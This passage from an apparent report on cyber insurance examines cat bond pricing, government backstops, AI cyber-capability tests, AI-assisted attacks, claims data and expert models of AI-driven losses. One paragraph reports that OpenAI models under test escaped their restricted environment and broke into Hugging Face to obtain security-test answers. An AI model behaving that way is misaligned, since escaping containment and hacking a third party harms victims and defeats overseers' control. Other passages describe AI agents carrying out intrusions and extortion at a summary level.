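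| Class | Size | Event losses it helps to cover | Annual chance of any payout | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

The payout chances are three points on Beazley's exceedance curve, and insurers seldom publish such curves. The chance of a loss of at least $500 million is 2.33%, falling to 0.98% for at least $1 billion, which implies a tail index of about 1.25 over that range. These are RMS's estimates, not the investors'. The Moody's model also gave the lowest market-wide losses of the three leading models.

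Class C's expected loss is 2.5 times Class A's, but its spread is only 1.5 times as high. Investors evidently want a substantial payment for taking any cyber risk, so a single multiple of expected loss would not fit every bond.

Part of that payment may reflect doubts about the model. Suppose an investor in Class A gives equal weight to RMS's expected loss of 0.82% and another model's estimate of 3.28%, which is four times as high. The average is 2.05%, which lowers the multiple from 8.5 to 3.4. An observer who sees only the price cannot distinguish this investor from one who fully trusts RMS but dislikes risk.

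Multiples can also change quickly. Beazley's three bonds of 2024 had an average multiple of 10.71, compared with 6.84 for the 2025 bond, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. The average spread fell from 12.25% to 8.83%, although the average modelled loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39%. Reading the spreads as probabilities would therefore suggest that the risk fell by more than a quarter in about a year. Gallagher Securities, which arranged the 2025 bond, says investors no longer demand extra spread for an unfamiliar product. Artemis thinks some of that extra spread remains, since cyber bonds issued in late 2025 had spreads averaging 6.49 times expected loss, compared with 2.44 times for all catastrophe bonds.

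The trigger on Beazley's bond limits what its price could reveal about AI. If AI helped criminals carry out 2,000 unrelated attacks that cost Beazley $1 million each, Beazley would lose $2 billion and the bond would pay nothing, because no single event reached $500 million. Chubb's $150 million bond, also from late 2025, was the first to base payment on total cyber losses over a whole year. Such a bond could pay out after many separate attacks, depending on which losses count.

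*Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports the investment manager Man Group's view that existing bonds can withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos. Man Group could be right, because a bond that pays only for enormous single events can be safe while ordinary attacks become much more common.

New prices would help show how investors reacted to Mythos, but there have been few. By early September, nobody had issued a new cyber bond of this type in 2026. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance market. Beazley sought at least $200 million from a new bond in November, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Artemis, 2026). The new bond's spread will be more informative if its modelled loss and trigger stay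 close to those of the 2025 bond.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Catastrophe bonds add little to the money available for a very large cyber event. The rating agency AM Best counted $1.235 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier (reported by Artemis). That is less than 4% of the $35 billion that insurers would lose in the worst malware scenario from Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' body, calls for more standardised policies, better models and bonds that are easier to trade in order to attract much more capital.

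Swiss Re and the London School of Economics go further in *The age of interconnected risks* (2026). They write that risks such as extreme cyber accumulation "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity", according to Hinton's *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital* (2026). They want governments, insurers and investors each to take a layer of the loss.

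The words "by definition" make this claim hard to test unless it comes with an amount. Georgiou concluded that the market would survive the $35 billion scenario, and both views can be right if "extreme" means a larger loss. Swiss Re also has an interest in the answer, since a government layer would protect reinsurers from their worst losses. The case is stronger for economic losses, most of which are uninsured. Anthropic's share prospectus contains a similar warning that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Companies list remote risks in such documents for legal protection, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is.

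Under a government backstop, the state pays the part of insurers' losses above some threshold. Pain argues that insurers would sell more cover if they knew the most they could lose, and that taxpayers would probably end up paying for much of a catastrophe anyway. The usual objection is that insurers and their clients would take less care if the state paid for the worst outcomes. A charge for the backstop would reduce that problem, but to set it, the government would need to estimate how likely it is to pay out. Estimates from the leading commercial models range from one $35 billion loss every 110 years to one every 400. If the government expected to pay $20 billion each time, the fair charge would be about $180 million a year at the higher frequency and $50 million at the lower.

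A backstop for insured losses would also miss much of the damage, because it would not cover firms without a policy or state-backed attacks that policies exclude. A government could require insurers to cover such attacks in exchange for its support, as the United States did for terrorism after 2001. Insurers would then have even less reason to estimate losses above the threshold, and their prices would contain less information about those losses than they do now.

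## The effect of AI seen so far in attacks and claims

Insurance prices contain little information about how AI affects cyber losses, so estimates have to start from attacks and claims. In tests, AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks in 2026. Investigators have also documented attacks carried out mostly by AI agents, but few of these have a known cost. At the insurer Coalition, the total number of claims per policy changed little up to the end of 2025, but claims for break-ins to business email accounts rose. Incident reports jumped in October 2026, and nobody has measured how much of that jump AI caused.

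### Tests of what models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short exercises in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must complete a long chain of steps.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did better than earlier models on both the exercises and the ranges. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial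 equipment. In May, AISI added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so the newer version's better result on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

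AISI also measures the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than even the faster trend. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results understate what the best models can do now.

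The ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no defenders watching the network and no defensive tools, and the model starts with network access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

This limits what an insurer can infer from the results. In the earlier example of an attack path, attackers got into 200 of 1,000 firms and did damage at 42. If an AI model always succeeded after getting in, the number of damaged firms would rise from 42 to 200, but only better methods of getting in could raise it further. The ranges also end when the model controls the network, so they do not test whether a criminal could make money from that control.

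AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker with the money for more tokens could probably get better results than AISI did.

Many criminals will not have access to the best models, or will have to get past their safeguards, but they can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that open-weight models reach the level of the best closed ones after four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that delay applied to Mythos Preview, criminals would have had an equivalent open model between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that the measured delay does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

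### Project Glasswing and the defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 50 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, access to Mythos Preview so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic said that by the launch the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Opinions differ on how new this ability is. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Weiss reports the view that skilled users could find many such flaws with older models up to a year earlier. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding usable flaws in websites, but that its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank when both had larger budgets. Weiss thinks the ability to exploit flaws is newer than the ability to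 find them. If so, claims from 2025 may already reflect some use of AI to find flaws, but little use of it to exploit them.

Glasswing could especially reduce correlated losses, because the products it covers include many single points of failure. But a patch for a browser flaw protects a client only once the client installs it, so firms that update slowly benefit later. Smaller defenders can also use AI. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

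Discovering flaws can also disrupt services, even if nobody exploits them. Satter reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October 2026 after researchers used AI to find old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

### Documented attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its AI both for advice and to carry out the intrusions. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Chubb quotes Anthropic's assessment that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but gives no cost. Espionage may produce few insurance claims even when it succeeds, since the victim's systems keep running and nobody demands a ransom.

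In July 2026, AI models carried out an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was testing the models for advanced cyber abilities, with some of their usual refusals reduced. They got out of the restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to get the answers to a security test. *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) reports that the intrusion affected internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. The company found no evidence that the models had altered the files it offers to the public.

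That last detail matters for losses because many firms download software and models from Hugging Face, so a change to the public files could have harmed them as well as the company itself. The incident is therefore evidence that an AI agent can reach a possible single point of failure, but it is not an example of a correlated loss. There was also no criminal motive. A model searching for test answers would not need to encrypt files or demand money, although it could still cause an expensive accident.

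Snape also describes JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign documented by the security company Sysdig. A person chose the target, and an AI agent then broke in, stole credentials and carried out the extortion. William Altman of CyberCube calls the campaign "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals could subscribe to from February 2026, had far more victims. It used AI to help subscribers get into email accounts, search them and decide how to profit from the contents. *Microsoft Disrupts AI-Powered EvilTokens Service Linked to 12,000 Hacked Inboxes* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the service compromised 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organisations. The victims included banks, healthcare providers and real estate firms, according to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026). Microsoft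 took the service offline in September, and British police arrested two men.

According to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), an Eviltokens subscription cost $1,500 to start and $500 a month, or $7,500 for the first year. Chubb describes a company that lost more than $100,000 when a new employee believed an email asking for payments to go to a different bank account. One fraud of that size would pay for 13 first-year subscriptions, so the service can be worth buying even if nearly all attempts fail.

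Some frauds involve no break-in. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a claim that Coalition handled this year, in which an employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive and then sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. The law firm supposedly handling the deal did not exist.

| Case | What AI did | Known victims | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
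| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Most of the intrusion | Technology firms, financial institutions, government agencies | Not known |
| Escaped OpenAI models, July 2026 | The whole intrusion | Hugging Face | Not known |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Intrusion and extortion, after a person chose the target | Not known | Not known |
| EvilTokens, February to September 2026 | Helped to open and search inboxes | 10,000 organisations | Not known |
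| Deepfake call at the engineering firm Arup, 2024 | Impersonation | Arup | £20 million |
| Deepfake call to a Coalition client, 2026 | Impersonation | One firm | $190,000 |

The table gives costs only for frauds. The loss from a fraud is easy to measure because it is the money the victim sent, while the cost of an intrusion depends on downtime, recovery and lawsuits that may take years. The fraud losses can overstate AI's effect, because a convincing impostor might have fooled the same employees by telephone without AI, and then AI would have added nothing to the loss.

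Governments have attributed other attacks to AI without giving costs. Britain's prime minister said attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government reported AI attacks on its digital infrastructure (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). India's national cyber response team warned of a group using AI tools against financial technology and cryptocurrency firms (Poireault, 2026, *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector*). The largest theft of the period was $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, or more than a third of the world's annual cyber insurance premiums. Satter reports it alongside a series of breaches that people attributed to AI, but doesn't say what AI did in the theft.

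### Counting attackers who use AI

CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. This is a poor measure of AI uplift. Suppose criminal groups carry out 1,000 attacks a year, including 200 by groups that use AI. If more groups start using AI to translate emails, the number of attacks by groups that use AI could rise by 89%, to 378, while the total stays at 1,000.

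Using AI can make an attack less effective. In AAP's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes criminals who did not understand cryptography and had AI write their ransomware. CrowdStrike found the flaws and defeated it, so the criminals did not get paid.

Researchers who study criminals directly have also found modest effects. In research involving the University of Strathclyde, AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled. Much of cybercrime already relied on automated tools and ready-made kits, so beginners had less to gain from AI. The researchers did see some more advanced automation, especially in deception and in running networks of fake accounts. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued in August 2026 that criminals usually change their methods when an old source of income closes, rather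 than when a new technology appears. That would explain slow adoption, but it does not rule out a quick change later, since ransomware claims rose sharply within about a year once criminals had found a better business model.

### What insurance claims show

Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders to examine where AI has increased claims and where it has not. Woods reports that the overall number of claims per policy stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but that claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox, became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising into 2026.

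Both findings can be true. If a quarter of all claims were for email compromise, a 30% rise in those claims would add only 7.5% to the total, and a small fall in other claims could offset it.

Woods writes of growing evidence that AI automation contributed to the rise. The explanation is plausible, because criminals used to write the messages and read stolen inboxes by hand, and AI can now do both. But AI's part in the measured 30% rise in claims is an inference. EvilTokens cannot have started the rise, since it appeared only in February 2026. Coalition warns that AI could raise claims and premiums further (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition: AI Cyberattacks Could Raise Insurance Claims*), but this is a forecast.

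Altman also forecasts that criminals will target small firms that were not previously worth a team's time, because they no longer need to be selective when a whole attack costs almost nothing. Chubb's claims figures for 2024 and 2025 allow a rough check of this forecast.

| Claims per 100 policies | Small clients, 2024 | Small clients, 2025 | Large clients, 2024 | Large clients, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
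| United States | 1.21 | 1.39 | 15.16 | 9.95 |
| Europe and UK | 0.85 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.75 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.28 | 0.29 | 12.98 | 14.22 |

In the first two regions, claims became more common among small clients and less common among large ones, as Altman's argument implies. The Australian figures do not fit this pattern, even though attackers there presumably have the same tools. Small clients in Europe had the same 1.58 claims per 100 policies in 2020, so the rise there is less impressive over a longer period. Chubb also does not separate claims that involved AI, and some of its claims are privacy lawsuits that do not require an attacker. These figures support Altman's argument weakly at best.

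### Why AI losses appear under other labels

Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an annual survey by the insurer Allianz, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz attributes the gap to how insurers classify claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). A loss involving AI may appear under cyber, product liability, or the policies that protect directors and officers from lawsuits, and most insurers have no way to track AI's role across all of these.

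Allianz divides AI losses into four types. A direct loss comes from an AI system's own mistake, as when a driver-assistance system allegedly fails to detect a vehicle. An AI-related loss comes from legal or management problems around AI, such as a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a product. In an AI-accelerated loss, AI increases the scale of harms such as fraud or cyberattacks. In an AI-dependency loss, AI makes a failure last longer or cost more but doesn't cause it. For example, one retailer that used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work had to go back to paper when the platform running the AI had an outage.

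Only the accelerated type is AI uplift in the sense relevant here, and it is probably the hardest of the four for an insurer to recognise. A retailer knows which AI systems it officially uses, but not what software a criminal used to write an email.

Allianz's Michael Daum says confirmed AI losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but a mislabelled claim still counts towards the insurer's total. If AI-enabled attacks had added a great many cyber claims by the end of 2025, the number of cyber claims per policy should have risen, unless something else pushed it down. Mislabelling therefore explains why insurers cannot see AI's share of claims, but it is not evidence that the share is large.

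The FBI reports that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025, a figure Hinton also cites. The true total may be higher because victims don't always notice that AI was used. Some of these crimes would also have succeeded without AI, so the figure may overstate how much AI added to losses.

### The jump in October 2026

Most of the 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms that Satter surveyed reported dramatic increases in October 2026, a much larger change than any in the earlier claims data.

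| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
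| Sophos | Flat, with billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. A Marsh executive said AI could account for "a significant number" of the incidents, judging from experience rather than a count.

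So many firms saw a rise that it is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. Some firms counted requests for help rather than incidents. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, and a victim that Sygnia rejects will call other firms. Three firms could then record the same attack as three requests. This repeated counting matters most for Wiz, which reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and for GuidePoint, which reported five times as many calls from regular customers.

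The effect on insured losses is even less certain. At Rapid7, all of the increase came from less serious intrusions, which would mostly raise attritional losses. At Sophos, the number of incidents did not change, but each took 23% more paid hours, which would raise severity. Many incidents reported to insurers never lead to a payment, and insurers will need months to determine their losses from October's incidents.

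### Why AI's share is hard to identify

No comparison group shows how many attacks would have happened without AI, because every criminal can get AI and every firm faces criminals who might use it. Comparing one year with the next does not solve the problem, since defences change as well. The relation is

claims this year = claims in the base year × u × d

where u is the factor by which AI in attackers' hands changed the number of claims, and d is the factor for everything else, including better defences. Coalition's total was about flat from 2022 to 2025, so u × d was about 1. If nothing else changed, AI had no effect. If better security would have cut claims by 20%, then d is 0.8 and u is 1.25, so AI increased claims by 25%. The totals fit both equally well. Chubb attributes the stable number of incidents in several markets in 2025 to better resilience and to detection systems that use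 AI, which makes a value of d below 1 plausible.

An insurer setting next year's price needs to know only the product of u and d. An AI developer deciding how strictly to safeguard a model needs to know u separately, as does a government assessing what would happen if attackers got a better model before defenders did.

More claims would help an insurer detect a change in their number, but not identify its cause. At Chubb's rate for small American clients, Coalition's 110,000 policies would produce about 1,500 claims a year. Random variation would rarely change that total by more than 7% from one year to the next, so Coalition could detect fairly small changes.

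Investigators could look for signs of AI in each attack, but attacks often leave no clear ones. A well-written email may come from a language model or from a criminal who writes well, and an unusually fast intrusion may come from an AI agent or an ordinary script. If the victim cannot find an investigator, nobody looks for these signs. The evidence about October may therefore be poorest for the weeks when attacks rose most.

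The other difficulty is that claims data lag behind attacks. Chubb's data end in December 2025, and Coalition's finding of a stable total covers the same period. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview later, so neither shows the effect of models at that level. Insurers took about a year to see the full effect of ransomware in 2019. If AI claims follow the same pattern, the cost of those from October 2026 will be clear only in late 2027.

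### Data that would identify it

Claims handlers could start by recording a few more facts about every attack: the date the attacker got in, the method used, how long after entry the damage began, and whether investigators found evidence of AI, found none or did not look. Without that last distinction, a blank entry looks like an attack without AI. Allianz is building a system to track AI claims by cause across all its types of insurance, which would be a good place to record these facts.

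AI developers have information that insurers lack. Anthropic could document the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used its model. If developers shared the dates and targets of the misuse they detect, under suitable privacy rules, insurers could check how many of those targets later made a claim and how much the claims cost. The data would leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, and their share is likely to grow as those models improve.

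Sudden changes in the tools available to criminals offer the best chance of a comparison group. For example, Microsoft acted against EvilTokens, a service designed to attack Outlook email accounts, so clients with other email systems can serve as the comparison. Suppose an insurer's Outlook clients had 60 email-compromise claims per 10,000 policies in the quarter before the service closed and 66 in the quarter after. Over the same period, claims among its other clients rose from 40 to 52 per 10,000, or by 30%. The same rise would have brought the Outlook group to 78, so the closure appears to have prevented 12 claims per 10,000 policies, or 15%. A before-and-after comparison of the Outlook clients alone would miss this effect, because their claims also rose.

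The estimate would be too low if the criminals had quickly moved to a similar service. It would also include the effect of the parts of EvilTokens that worked without AI, so the insurer would need to make the same estimate for a phishing service that did not use AI and compare the two. Coalition and other large insurers probably already have most of the claims data for this, since they record which email systems many of their clients use.

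## Expert-judgement models of AI-enabled attacks

Claims data cannot separate AI's effect from other changes, and they do not cover future AI models. Some researchers therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. They split an attack into parts, ask specialists how much AI would change each part, and combine the answers into an expected loss. One such study estimates that AI could add billions of dollars a year to the expected damage from a single kind of attack. But these estimates come from very few specialists, and modest disagreements about the parts make the total vary widely.

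### Nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models that all use the same formula:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In insurance terms, the first three factors give the frequency and the last is the severity.

The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They also removed attacks for which they expected AI to make little difference, which helps explain why most of the remaining models show some uplift. They graded attackers on RAND's "operational capacity" scale, which runs from OC1 (an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000) to OC5 (about 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion). The last column compares expected loss without AI to expected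 loss if attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

| Attack | Attacker | Target | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, regional banks | Rise |
| Password theft for resale | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Rise |
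| Ransomware | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Large firms | Fall |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Rise |
| Sabotage | OC4 | Large electricity company | Rise |
| Espionage | OC5 | Defence contractor | Fall |

### The small-firm ransomware model

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, ransomware against smaller firms. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million to spend. They seek an average ransom of about $100,000 from firms with 75–250 employees. The experts started their discussion from a figure of about 200 such groups.

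The researchers first built a baseline scenario in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a specialist reviewed the result. They took the stages of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives, and kept those at which failure would end the attack. Each stage's probability is the chance of success for a group that has passed the previous stage. In the baseline, a group gets into the victim's network in 60% of attempts and, once inside, manages to run its own software 50% of the time, so 30% of attempts pass both stages.

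Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to link these figures to AI. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five for the experts. For each task, the experts imagined an AI that could solve it and all the easier ones, then estimated what attackers with unrestricted access to that AI could do.

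Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. An estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online, and all of them answered again.

Some experts thought AI would bring new groups into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill is not the main barrier, citing the ransomware gang LockBit, which had asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. They also disagreed about whether AI would raise ransoms, since a better attacker might find more damaging data to threaten a firm with, but the firm can still pay only what it can afford.

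The final step is a simulation. A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the loss. Repeating these draws many times, with a new random pick of expert each time, gives a range for the expected annual loss. The next table shows one such calculation. The 200 groups and the baseline chances of 60% and 50% come from Murray and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

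| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Chance of then running software | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of passing all later stages | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $360 million | $1.25 billion | 3.5 |

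The expected loss rises 3.5 times, even though no factor rises by more than a third. Because probabilities cannot exceed one, AI could raise the loss only 3.3 times by making the first two stages certain to succeed. The formula sets no limit on the other factors, such as the number of groups or attempts. The nine experts disagreed most about these unlimited factors, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

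### Human and simulated experts

Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five invented experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm ransomware model to compare them with the human group. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the model multiplies the estimates together. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of groups, attempts and damage, their expected loss would be an eighth as large. In the actual results,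 the human experts' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the other results may be too low. But nobody knows the true uplift, so the human experts may instead have guessed too high. The comparison tests whether a language model can imitate a panel of experts, which would save time, but not whether either group's estimates are accurate.

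The falls for espionage and large-firm ransomware are especially doubtful. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is plausible. But the researchers identify a second, purely statistical cause. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with a mean of

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a ransom has a best guess of $1 million and limits of $0.5 million and $10 million. Its mean is $2.4 million. A simulated expert says that AI would raise the best guess to $1.1 million, but gives narrower limits of $0.8 million and $1.5 million. The mean drops to $1.1 million, so the model shows AI cutting the ransom by more than half, although the expert expected AI to increase it. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the models where estimated risk rose.

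For this reason, the broad patterns are more useful than the ranking of the nine attacks. Murray and colleagues also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. No single factor explains most of the uplift in every model. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police. In the models, AI brought more ransomware groups to small firms but few more to large ones. This is consistent with Chubb's American and European claims figures for 2025, although neither source is strong evidence. In all nine models, losses were higher with AI that could solve every benchmark task than with late-2025 AI.

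### GovAI's worm model

Halstead and Righetti used a much simpler model of a single type of attack, a worm that encrypts or destroys data on a very large number of computers. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is obtaining an "elite exploit", their term for code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. In April 2017 a group leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both WannaCry and NotPetya used them within about two months.

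The leak is good evidence that elite exploits matter, but suggests they are not enough. Anyone could download the leaked code, yet only states used it for major worms. Other attackers may have been unable to build the rest of a worm in the few months before most firms installed the patch.

The survey asked respondents to assume that a study at the end of 2025 showed that access to leading AI models enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop elite exploits within three months. It also asked them to assume, by default, that anyone could download these models and that the models had no safeguards.

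The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the survey, to which 33 people were invited. In the first wave, in mid-2025, 13 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts responded. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, the number of respondents fell from 21 to 17, of whom only four were experts. All respondents received a short version of the study without its own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers.

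The model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are capable of launching such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the annual chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected annual cost of the first major worm. The model leaves out later worms because the first might inspire imitators or lead firms to improve their security.

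The next table gives the estimates assuming no further progress in AI. "Able" is the median chance of developing an elite exploit multiplied by the median chance of completing the rest of the worm. "Own" means Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

| Attackers | Able: own | Able: experts | Able: forecasters | Willing: own | Willing: experts | Willing: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
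| Professional hackers working alone | 0.01% | 0% | 0.04% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten | 2% | 0.05% | 13% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea | 33% | 15% | 67% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 92% | 94% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Putting these figures into the formula gives an annual chance of an attack of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the forecasters. The comparison is rough, because combining medians can give a different result from combining each person's answers and then taking the median. Halstead and Righetti report that the three groups broadly agree on the order of magnitude of the risk. The groups' median answers are much further apart than that, mainly because the groups disagree about whether states and organised groups would want to release such a worm.

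The historical record fits the lower figure better. In Johansmeyer's list of major attacks, 2017 is the only year from 2009 to 2023 with a major worm. If the annual chance of an attack is 4%, the chance of at most one such year in 15 is 87%. It falls to 7% if the annual chance is 26%, and to less than 1% if it is 38%. The experts may still be right about the present if states have become more willing to take the risk.

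### What the assumed advance adds

In the model, the assumed advance would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, with wide uncertainty. The estimate depends largely on whether AI would help with the whole worm or only with the exploit.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a professional hacker working alone has a 0.1% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit and an 8% chance of being able to do the rest. If AI raises the 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else, the annual chance of an attack rises by about 1.6 percentage points. For a worm that costs between $10 billion and $150 billion, that increases expected losses by between $0.2 billion and $2.4 billion a year. If AI also raises the 8% to 50%, the increase is between $1 billion and $15 billion a year. The second case seems more realistic because, as Halstead and Righetti point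 out, both tasks depend on general coding ability.

The formula also handles large classes of attackers awkwardly. It multiplies the chance that a randomly chosen hacker is able by the chance that at least one hacker in the class is willing. If 2% of hackers are able and there is an 85% chance that at least one is willing, the formula gives a 1.7% chance of an attack. But if ability and willingness are independent, the chance that at least one hacker is both able and willing is about 3.7%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

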